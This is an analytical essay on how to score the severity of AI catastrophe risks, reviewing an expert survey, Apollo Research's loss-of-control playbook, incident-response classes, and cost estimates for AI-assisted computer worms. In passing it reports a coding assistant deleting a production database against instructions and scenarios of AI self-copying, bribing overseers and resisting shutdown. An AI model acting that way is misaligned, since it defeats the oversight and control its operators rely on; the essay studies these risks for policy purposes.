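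The survey doesn't give the chance of more than a million deaths. For example, one expert might see a 20% chance of that outcome. Another might see a 1% chance of it, a 15% chance of a purely financial loss above the threshold, and a 4% chance of authoritarian lock-in without mass death. Both would put 20 points on level 5. If the experts followed the instructions, the panel's average probability of more than a million deaths from dangerous capabilities is at most 21.5%, and it could be far lower.

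Comparisons with other forecasts do little to confirm the panel's estimates. Saeri and colleagues say these estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. A thousand deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, so agreement on that question is weak support for a claim about mass death. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues rightly treat these as hard to compare with the panel's estimates, because the tournaments' threshold was so much higher.

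They also argue that many risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That is hard to dispute if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clear if it is $100 billion in damage, which a single hurricane has caused. The frameworks they cite come from dam safety, where the main concern is the people living downstream.

The researchers caution that the percentages are the panel's beliefs, measured against one particular rubric, not real-world frequencies. They also caution that the 10% line is only a convenient reference point, and that small changes to the anchors could push a risk across it. The experts know about AI risks but have no proven record as forecasters, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have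 been more likely to take part. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey.

The ranking of the risks has better support than the percentages. In a separate question that didn't use the rubric, the researchers asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, so the price of a death could not directly affect the answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. All three are also among the top five by severity. Other risks ranked very differently on the two measures, such as overreliance on AI systems, which was eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. This may mean that the rubric misses something people care about, or that experts worry differently about risks outside their own field.

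### Harm to AI systems

One of the 24 risks is that people will mistreat AI systems that can suffer, but none of the ten kinds of harm includes AI systems as possible victims. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and adapt it where appropriate, which many found difficult.

One panellist was almost certain there was no such harm, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might immediately cause far more suffering than all factory farming has. The expert can't express that view on the scale, even by putting a tiny number of points on level 5, because that level covers both harm equal to a $100 billion loss and harm greater than all the animal suffering in history. Another panellist thought current systems very probably couldn't suffer and expected the damage to come from people who wrongly believed they could. That is harm to humans, so the two experts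 were answering different questions.

Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings don't mean experts consider it unimportant. But they still included it when they said that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. Since its ratings are too unclear to plot, limiting that claim to the other 23 risks would have been more consistent. They also note that the rubric probably undercounts harm to animals.

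### Why use one rubric at all

The researchers defend the scale by saying that they could not have compared 24 such different risks without a shared rubric, and that they used the best one they could find. They concede that the anchors may not match and think that fixing them would take a separate Delphi study. This is a fair reply to anyone who would prefer no rubric, because each expert would then have decided privately what "catastrophic" meant. The answers would have contained the same disagreements about deaths and dollars, and nobody could have checked them. The researchers published every threshold, so readers can see the scale's flaws.

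The decision to collect only one set of points per risk is harder to defend. Asking about all ten kinds of harm separately would have required ten times as many severity ratings in a survey that was already long, and busy experts would probably have given up. But the researchers could have asked one more question about each risk, which was what kind of harm the experts had in mind when they put points on level 5. The answers would have shown how much of the 21.5% was about people dying.

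## Scoring loss of control in dollars and by the cost of stopping it

The MIT survey gave each kind of harm its own column, and the columns didn't match. Another way to compare harms is to convert them all into money, as Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* does for loss of control. Apollo studies whether AI models can deceive the people who test them. It published the playbook in November 2025 because lawmakers and companies had begun to write "loss of control" into rules without agreeing on what it meant.

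The European Union's Code of Practice, for example, covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2025, an expert review, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In one recent case, a coding assistant wiped a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. That fits a broad reading of the European definition but not the report's, because people regained control easily.

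### From 130 works to 12 prices

In the playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to settle what "loss of control" means by looking at the disasters that researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome fitting at least one of four definitions in policy documents. That left 40 scenarios. They then dropped those whose economic cost they couldn't estimate, which left 12.

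For six of the 12, they found a published estimate of a similar event, and for the rest they did a rough calculation. The scores in the last column come from Apollo's formula, explained below.

| Scenario | Basis of the price | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself and steals "billions" | a low reading of "billions" | $3 billion | 64 |
| Email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | a year's medical costs for 2.74 million more American patients | $6.3 billion | 66 |
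| AI systems black out power grids | unmet demand in the US and EU over three months | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed forces clash in Asia | trade lost in a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Security AI locks people out of infrastructure | two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
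| People shut down an automated economy | the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| AI releases a lethal virus | 25–35% of humanity dead, at $50,000 each | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Some of these prices are very rough. For the locked infrastructure, Stix and colleagues imagined Hurricane Sandy, and then Hurricane Maria, hitting the entire United States, and averaged the results of $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. They priced the automated economy's shutdown at 15% of one year's world output, an estimate they call extremely conservative, although the scenario describes "decades of economic dislocation". The prices of the two pandemics are hard to compare because one reflects the economic cost of Covid-19 and the other is the number of deaths multiplied by a value per life.

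The last filter also favours disasters that are easy to price. Extinction is one, because nobody has to estimate how many people would survive, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why it makes up a third of the list. They left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer determine their own future, because its outcome is too uncertain. The 28 scenarios without a price may be just as bad as the 12 with one.

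### Severity, persistence and three degrees

The playbook describes each scenario by its severity and its persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which requires stopping both the AI system from doing anything further and the process it has already started. One can be harder to stop than the other. If an AI system released a virus, engineers might switch the system off the same day while the virus went on spreading for years.

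Stix and colleagues then divide events into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The wiped database is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, and extinction is the main example.

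The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which listed the events that could seriously affect national security. A flood or hurricane qualified if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, while the threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. The result is close to the $1 billion in the state laws. They set the upper line at existential catastrophe, but they found no numerical definition of one and describe their boundary as illustrative.

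The upper limit of the bounded degree is about 390,000 times its lower limit, so it includes both a theft of $3 billion and a pandemic that kills 30% of humanity. Those two events need very different preparations, and Stix and colleagues expect later research to subdivide the category.

They also infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover deviations, since none of the 12 scenarios costs less than $1.4 billion. This is weak evidence for what a regulator should count. People who write about the dangers of advanced AI mostly describe disasters, because a wiped database wouldn't support their argument. The better argument is that officials will stop paying attention to the term if it's applied to every disobedient chatbot.

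### The formula

To plot the scenarios, Stix and colleagues turned dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

The logarithm of an amount is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that amount, so a loss of $1 scores 0. The score is the logarithm of the loss as a percentage of the logarithm of $550 trillion, the rounded price of extinction, so extinction scores 100.

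| Amount | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 billion, the lower line | 9.146 | 62 |
| $30 billion, the stated price of the cheapest scenario | 10.477 | 71 |
| $550 trillion, extinction | 14.740 | 100 |

The 12 scenarios occupy the top 36 points. These figures would put them in only the top 29, but the playbook's appendix lists two of them at $3 billion and $6.3 billion, below the stated minimum of $30 billion.

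The scores crowd together at the top mostly because the scale starts at $1. Half of the 100 points cover losses below $23 million, which no national government would treat as an emergency. A tenfold increase in damage adds less than seven points, so the gap between 84 for the blackouts and 100 for extinction represents a 240-fold difference in damage. Readers of the original plot could easily conclude that all the scenarios are about equally bad. If the scale started at $1.4 billion instead, a loss of $30 billion would score 24 and the theft of $3 billion would score 6.

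### One estimate on two axes

The plot has severity on one axis and persistence on the other, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so all 12 points lie on a diagonal line. Readers therefore can't use the plot to find threats that are severe but easy to stop, or mild but almost impossible to stop.

Stix and colleagues give reasons for using money on each axis. Economic losses tend to rise with the number of people harmed, as studies of wars, pandemics and hurricanes have found. They also tend to rise with duration, as in blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises. The scenarios rarely describe how long the harm would last, so the researchers had little else to measure. They concede that money may not be a perfect proxy and that severity and persistence are not always equivalent. They suggest others might measure severity by damage to health or wellbeing instead.

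These are good reasons to expect the two to be related, but there are important exceptions. The two-day computer outage from the section on legal thresholds cost $6.4 billion and scores 66.5 for persistence. The email assistant, at $6.3 billion a year, has the same score, although people in that scenario need years just to notice what is happening. The theft has the lowest persistence score because its dollar figure includes only the stolen money. Yet the AI system in that scenario has spread illicit copies of itself, bribes people to approve its work and harasses anyone who tries to stop it.

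An analyst could record persistence as the estimated number of days needed to stop the AI system and the number needed to stop the harm. These estimates would be uncertain, but they would measure persistence directly.

Apollo Research describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and presents it as a vocabulary for policymakers. It works well as a vocabulary, though its scores are much less useful. Each of the three degrees has a description in words, so officials can use them without the formula.

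### Where the price of extinction comes from

The $543.5 trillion figure is the average of two estimates. The first is $487 trillion, the world's total wealth, on the grounds that all of it would lose its value if humanity died out. This includes houses, land and shares but assigns no value to human lives. The second is $600 trillion, from *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by the American judge Richard Posner, who was writing about asteroids and particle accelerators.

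Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book, how Posner got his number. Posner doubled six billion deaths to allow for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000. He accepted that such calculations normally value a life in a rich country at a few million dollars, but he cut the value by a factor of a hundred for risks with a probability below one in a million.

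Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. Posner argued, for example, that people tend to ignore very small risks, but Parson replies that people often overestimate such risks when the danger is unfamiliar or frightening. He also notes that Posner used the reduced value only as a lower bound, for the two least likely risks in the book. Stix and colleagues therefore used a deliberately low figure for improbable asteroid strikes as an ordinary estimate for AI.

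This also mixes likelihood into a severity score. Posner's rule would give any risk above one in a million the normal value per life. He used $2 million per life for a more likely asteroid strike, and at that value the same 12 billion lives come to $24 quadrillion. Many AI researchers put the risk far above his cutoff. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

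| Way of pricing extinction | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $487 trillion | 99.6 |
| Posner's reduced value, $50,000 per life | $600 trillion | 100.3 |
| The same lives at $2 million each | $24 quadrillion | 111 |
| Eight billion living people at $10 million each | $80 quadrillion | 115 |

At $10 million per death, $550 trillion equals only 55 million deaths. That is within the range of estimates for the death toll of the 1918 influenza, from which humanity recovered.

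The low value per life can even make extinction cost less than a smaller disaster. Posner priced an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his price for extinction, because the smaller strike was likely enough for him to use the normal value per life. According to the magazine Reason, he also priced a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The playbook avoids this reversal by using $50,000 per life for both its lethal virus and extinction. At $10 million per life, the virus would cost about $24 quadrillion and score 111 on a scale that should end at 100.

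### Whether extinction can have a price

Some critics reject dollar scoring altogether. An opinion piece in Mises Daily called Posner's $600 trillion figure an unintentional *reductio ad absurdum*, because some things have no dollar value. The objection has some merit, since a price normally reflects what people would give up to keep something or accept for losing it, and nobody could be compensated for extinction.

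However, a government that refuses to put a price on extinction still decides how much to spend on preventing it. Posner used that spending to calculate the probability of extinction it implies. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids, and dividing that by a price of $600 trillion for extinction gives a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 150 million. If the real chance is much higher, the country is spending too little. A very rough price is enough for this check when the two probabilities are far apart.

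A rough estimate of the risk is not enough when the expected loss is close to the benefit. Parson shows this with Posner's example of a particle collider that might, on a far-fetched theory, destroy the Earth. Posner estimated that the collider was worth $400 million after costs. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, which gave an expected loss of $500 million over ten years, and concluded that the project should not go ahead. With another team's upper bound of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is worth building. Parson doubts that such figures would decide the matter, since the real dispute is between people who value caution and people who value discovery.

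Jones avoids the problem by pricing the risk to each living person. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, that could justify spending 5–10% of income each year, before allowing for how well the spending works. Jones's full model allows for that, and in most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile. The exceptions combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

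The value of a statistical life is unreliable for a risk as large as 1%, but Jones's model partly corrects for this because people in it value each remaining dollar more as they give up more income.

Counting future generations makes the biggest difference to the price. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes an estimate that values all present and future lives at $50,000 each. The total is $150 quintillion, which implies about three quadrillion people and a score of 137. That estimate would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike, more than nine times what the world produced in a year.

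Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, say that this kind of argument "overshoots" because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future people count for nothing, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people alive today.

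That is probably the right basis for a budget, but a poor one for a severity score. If only living people count, the death of everyone is about 1% worse than the death of 99% of humanity, even though the surviving 1% would be 80 million people who might rebuild. Jones addresses this by giving future generations a separate term, which readers can set to zero or to a higher value. A threat profile could similarly give the number of deaths and state separately whether humanity could recover.

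### Control that is costly or impossible to regain

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts incidents without putting a dollar value on extinction. He first asks whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", terms he takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Even if regaining control is impossible, people might survive indefinitely with no say over their future, which is the outcome that Stix and colleagues left out.

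He then puts incidents into three classes according to the response they justify:

| Class | Response that the incident justifies |
|---|---|
| 0 | local measures, affecting no more than a single data centre |
| 1 | significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as computing and networks |
| 2 | a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure |

The class does not depend on the cause. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial incidents, in which a system deliberately undermines human control. Automatic cut-outs, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse, suit accidents. Against an adversarial system, officials would increase restrictions step by step and lift them only after checking that the threat had gone, because lifting them too early could undo their progress.

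Whether stopping an incident is "costly" or "impossible" depends on preparation as well as on the AI system. If people can always shut down a power station by hand, an incident that would otherwise be impossible to stop is only very expensive to stop. Assessors therefore have to state which safeguards they assume when they score persistence, just as an impact score needs a non-containment assumption.

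Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify that it was real, that he says little about cooperation between countries, and that the boundaries between his classes are vague.

### The harm done by stopping it

Gruetzemacher's classes highlight the harm caused by stopping an AI system, which a worst-case score usually leaves out. He expects that a Class 2 response could harm billions of people by interrupting their medical care, food and water. An AI system that can be stopped only by cutting off a country's networks is a worse threat than one that can be stopped by isolating a single building, even if both would do the same damage when left alone.

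Covid-19 showed how large this cost can be. Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP because people limited their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. One of Apollo's 12 prices, the $16.7 trillion for the automated economy scenario, also consists of such costs. It is the damage from the "best case", in which people manage to shut the system down.

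Analysts need to keep the damage from a threat separate from the cost of stopping it, so that they don't count either one twice. Adding the cost of a shutdown to a dollar estimate that already includes it will overstate the harm, while leaving that cost out entirely will make a threat that is expensive to stop look too mild.

Gruetzemacher also proposes that a class of response becomes justified when the damage to society roughly equals the damage the response would do. Taken literally, this could mean waiting too long, because a system that spreads may have done very little damage at the point when stopping it would be least harmful. It would be better to compare the response's damage with the future damage it is likely to prevent. Gruetzemacher seems to have this in mind for Class 2, where he writes that the *threat* must exceed the cost of the shutdown.

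### Stopping now or waiting a week

Suppose AI agents are running on computers without authorization. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the agents are spreading out of control and a 90% chance of a false alarm. Restricting networks today would cost $20 billion and have an 80% chance of stopping the agents if the danger is real. Officials could instead wait a week and find out for certain. If they wait and the danger is real, the agents will do $200 billion of damage and the shutdown needed to stop them will cost another $300 billion. The same $500 billion loss follows if officials act today and the restrictions fail. All these figures are invented.

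| Choice | Cost if a false alarm (90%) | Average cost if real (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict networks today | $20 billion | $120 billion | $30 billion |
| Wait a week | $0 | $500 billion | $50 billion |

The $120 billion is the $20 billion for the restrictions plus an expected loss of $100 billion, from a 20% chance of losing $500 billion. Acting today is the better choice, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. It remains the better choice as long as the chance of real danger is above 5%.

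If the cost of the later shutdown is left out, the expected cost falls to $20 billion for waiting but only to $24 billion for acting today, so officials would wrongly wait. Leaving out the cost of today's restrictions causes the opposite mistake, because acting today would look free and officials would do it at every alarm.

The worst-case score doesn't help with this decision. The worst outcome is a loss of $500 billion if officials wait, and $520 billion if they act today and the restrictions fail. Apollo's formula gives both a score of 79, and the exact figures make waiting look slightly better. To choose well, officials need to know the probabilities, the cost of each response and the chance that it will work.

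The calculation resembles a rule that the American judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence cases, under which people should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss. Parson adds the important correction that the precaution has to reduce the loss. If the restrictions had only a 20% chance of working, they would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm at a cost of $20 billion, so waiting would be better.

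### No agreed trigger

Officials would have little time to do this arithmetic during an incident, so agreeing on a trigger in advance would help. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. The companies' safety frameworks also had no consistent approach to raising the alarm.

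Analysts can add up losses only after they have happened, so Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold can't serve as the trigger. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A useful trigger would therefore rely on early signs, such as a system running where nobody authorized it, but researchers haven't agreed on which signs give the best warning.

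The companies that build the systems would probably have to apply the trigger first. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without major new regulation, only they are likely to be able to stop an adversarial incident before it goes beyond Class 0. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation rules and rehearse them regularly. A company that acts early pays for the interruption, but most of the benefit goes to others, so it has a reason to wait longer than the public would want.

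## Estimating the worst case of an AI-enabled computer worm

No AI system has yet escaped control on the scale of Gruetzemacher's top class, so analysts have to estimate the cost of that threat from imagined events. For computer worms, they can start from past attacks, as Halstead and Righetti (2026) do in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Halstead and Righetti estimate that two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and that worse versions could have cost about $100 billion.

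Both were data-damaging worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt the data on many computers. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that only clog networks or recruit computers for later attacks, because these seem able to do less damage. They also leave out worms that can rewrite their own code after release, so their estimate covers a worm that an AI system helps to write but not one that an AI system steers.

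The worst-case estimate includes lost revenue, reduced consumption, repairs, and legal and insurance costs, but not deaths. The hospital worm from the first section would cause 10,000 deaths, valued at $141 billion using the central US value of a statistical life. Those deaths alone would give it a higher score than the total of all the losses included in the worst-case estimate.

### What the 2017 worms cost

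Both attacks used hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency that April. WannaCry struck in May and infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. NotPetya followed in June. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, but it also spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. It infected about 664,000 computers, three-quarters of them in Ukraine.

The best evidence on NotPetya comes from Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who found eight companies outside Ukraine that had reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. They compared the companies' customers with similar firms that had no such supplier, and estimated a further loss of $7.3 billion. The sum may be too high, because rival firms probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti also started from a Ukrainian minister's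 claim that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its GDP and got a worldwide loss of only $2.6 billion, a figure they trust less.

The WannaCry figure is much less reliable. Halstead and Righetti got an upper limit of $4 billion by multiplying 230,000 computers by NotPetya's loss of about $17,000 per computer. They got a lower limit of about $1 billion by scaling up an estimate that English hospitals lost £6 million, using assumptions they call "highly subjective". A simpler scaling, by the share of the English health budget lost, gives $4.4 billion with that hospital estimate and $68 billion with the health department's figure of £92 million. Whether WannaCry crossed the $1 billion threshold in the American state laws depends on which estimate is used.

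Better records of cyberattacks may never exist. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* notes that data are sparse and that victims sometimes hide attacks, so past events alone are a poor guide to how large an extreme loss could be.

### Removing the limits

To get from the actual losses to a worst case, Halstead and Righetti ask what held the two worms back. They find three limits:

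- WannaCry contained a kill switch, apparently by mistake. A researcher triggered it about seven hours into the attack by registering a web address.
- NotPetya's makers aimed it at one country.
- Both worms relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017, so many computers were already safe.

Taking these limits away amounts to a non-containment assumption, though only a partial one, because people can still unplug their computers and repair them.

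The main calculation is for WannaCry. Before the kill switch stopped it, the number of infected computers was doubling about every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti assume that this growth continues and that no computer has the patch, which leaves about 400 million vulnerable. They start from a loss of $2 billion (within their range of $1–4 billion), or about $8,700 per infected computer. Four more hours of spread would have brought the totals to 2 million infected computers and $21 billion in losses. Eight more hours would have brought them to 24 million and $210 billion, and twelve to 248 million and $2.2 trillion.

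Halstead and Righetti tried two cruder methods for NotPetya. If the worm had cost the whole world 0.5% of its output, as the minister claimed it cost Ukraine, the loss would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, the share that a Ukrainian official reported for his country, replacing those 100 million machines at $500 each would have cost $50 billion, although Halstead and Righetti give the figure as $25 billion.

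### Hours of spread and days of repair

A fixed loss per computer hides the effect of recovery time, which is often what makes an attack expensive. Maersk's experience gives a rough way to separate clean-up costs from losses due to downtime. CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), a worm scenario by Cambridge researchers working with insurers, records that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, at an estimated cost of up to $300 million, or about $6,100 per machine. CyRiM puts clean-up at $350 per device, so the remaining $5,800 is mostly lost business, or about $580 per machine for each day of the repair.

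Maersk was hardly a typical victim, but its figures are good enough to show which input matters more. The table applies them to WannaCry's growth:

| Extra hours of spread | Computers infected | Loss with 5 days' repair | With 10 days | With 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 million | $26 billion | $49 billion | $96 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $78 billion | $150 billion | $290 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $250 billion | $480 billion | $930 billion |

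If the worm spreads for two more hours, the loss triples. Doubling the repair time from ten days slightly less than doubles the loss, so repairs would have to take about 31 days to triple it.

This holds only while the worm is still doubling. Once it has reached nearly every vulnerable computer, extra hours add nothing to the total, which then depends on the repair time. An analyst scoring a worst case should therefore focus first on how far the worm spreads before it runs out of targets or somebody stops it, which is hard to predict from the growth rate in the first seven hours.

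### From trillions back to $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti doubt their own largest estimates. They doubt losses above $200 billion because a worm slows down as it runs out of new computers to infect, probably after reaching a third to a half of them, and defenders use the time to disconnect and repair machines. They also doubt losses above $100 billion because damage grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the other 90% would add little damage. They call this second adjustment a "subjective guess".

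Halstead and Righetti reached the $100 billion figure by judging which results to disbelieve, rather than by using a formula. They support it with CyRiM's scenario, in which a worm costs between $85 billion and $193 billion. That worm infects tens of millions of computers, which they calculate is 1.5–3.6% of the world total, and costs about $2,700 per infected computer.

That support is weaker than it looks, because CyRiM's worm arrives by email and needs someone to open an attachment. Halstead and Righetti are worried about worms that spread without any user action, which they acknowledge may get further.

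Other experts expect a much wider spread. The analytics firm CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re surveyed 93 cybersecurity specialists on questions for which data are limited or don't exist, according to Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*. CyberCube's *Key Insights Into Systemic Cyber Risk* reports their estimate that severe malware could infect 25% of systems and fully compromise about 15%. *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* (Araullo, 2025) reports that the specialists saw no plausible case above 50%.

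If "systems" means roughly the same 2 billion computers, 15% is 300 million. A total loss of $100 billion would then be $333 per infected computer, which is less than CyRiM's clean-up cost alone, before counting lost business. Either the specialists expect far too many infections or $100 billion is too low for the worst plausible outcome. The disagreement is about how well networks would contain a worm, and it can't be settled from the two attacks of 2017, because one stopped early and the other targeted a single country.

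Defences have also improved since 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code. Halstead and Righetti therefore set a rough range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today, though their risk model starts the range at $1 billion and another calculation uses $10 billion to $100 billion. They took the $150 billion from CyRiM's scenarios as an upper bound. But CyRiM describes even its $193 billion version as the 95th percentile and states that it is not the upper limit of potential losses.

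### What AI adds

Halstead and Righetti argue that most attackers can't launch such a worm because they can't make an "elite exploit", their term for code that breaks into widely used software without any action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. In 2017 the leak supplied a ready-made elite exploit, and both attacks followed within about two months. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. If AI made elite exploits easy to make again, many people might be willing to use them.

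This is mostly a claim about likelihood. But AI could also raise the impact by helping attackers avoid mistakes like WannaCry's kill switch, finding flaws for which no fix exists, and helping people who want to cause as much destruction as possible. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, but a fix protects users only once they install it. Halstead and Righetti think this takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of common software, and that AI would raise the risk during that time. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous.

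To put numbers on this, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents compared a world with no further AI progress to one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. They assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. These are the median answers for 2026:

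| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with AI help | 41% | 15% |
| Expected loss from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with AI help | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The answers to the two questions are inconsistent. Using the chances in the first row and damages of $10 billion to $100 billion per worm, Halstead and Righetti calculate an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. Both figures are close to historical losses, which they put at about $1 billion a year since 2009. The two groups' direct estimates of $15 billion and $10 billion are several times higher, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible.

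Much of the gap may come from the worst case. The calculation stops at $100 billion, but the respondents, when asked for the whole range, gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year. That chance alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected loss. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times the British government's usual cutoff for a plausible risk, so on these forecasts the worst plausible year for worms would cost at least $1 trillion.

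Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their estimates are very uncertain. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and they want readers to treat the results as "order-of-magnitude guides". Using their own model, which multiplies attackers' abilities, their willingness and the damage, they estimate that AI help would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected loss from the first major worm. They are more confident that elite exploits are the bottleneck than they are about any sum of money. The two groups broadly agreed about that bottleneck.

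The forecasts of when AI would reach this level quickly became dated. The median forecasts are 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters in the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 in its body. All were made before Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos in April 2026. An earlier model had produced two working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181 for the same flaws. These are Anthropic's own results, and no single exploit it described met all the criteria for an elite one. Halstead and Righetti still find it difficult to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach the level in their scenario.

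### What insurers count

Insurers estimate the worst case because one worm could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Their published figures range from $10 billion to $16 trillion, mostly because they measure different things.

In the mildest version of CyRiM's scenario, criminals encrypt the data on nearly 30 million devices within 24 hours. The total loss of $85 billion consists of $50 billion in lost productivity and consumption, $8 billion for clean-up, $1 billion in ransoms and $26 billion in indirect losses at other firms. Counting only clean-up would capture less than a tenth of that loss. The total excludes losses at public institutions, such as public hospitals.

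Insurers would pay only $10 billion of the $85 billion loss in the mildest version, and $27 billion of the $193 billion loss in the most severe. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* puts all insured cyber losses in 2025 at $4–6 billion, so even the mildest version would cost insurers about two normal years of claims. The $10 billion figure is the correct measure of the insurance industry's exposure, but it would be too low by a factor of eight as a score for the threat itself.

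Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, later worked with the same Cambridge centre to model an attack on a major payments system, and estimated a far larger loss of $3.5 trillion in world GDP over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

| Estimate | Loss | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti, worst-case worm | about $100 billion | worldwide economic loss from one attack |
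| CyRiM, total | $85–193 billion | private companies' losses, including indirect ones |
| CyRiM, insured | $10–27 billion | claims that insurers pay |
| Lloyd's, payments attack | $2.2–16 trillion | world GDP lost over five years |

Spread evenly, $3.5 trillion over five years is $700 billion a year, still seven times Halstead and Righetti's figure. The rest of the difference comes from the target. A worm damages computers one at a time, whereas the failure of a payments system stops trade even between companies whose computers still work. An analyst who found both figures under the heading "major cyberattack" might mistake them for estimates of the same event.

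Lloyd's also publishes an expected loss of $140 billion, which is close to CyRiM's totals but is not a worst case. The probabilities behind it are ambiguous. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of occurring in the next five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would have a chance of about 3.3% in one year and about 16% in five. If the percentages are yearly, the expected loss over five years is nearly five times the published figure.

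### Multiplying the steps of an attack

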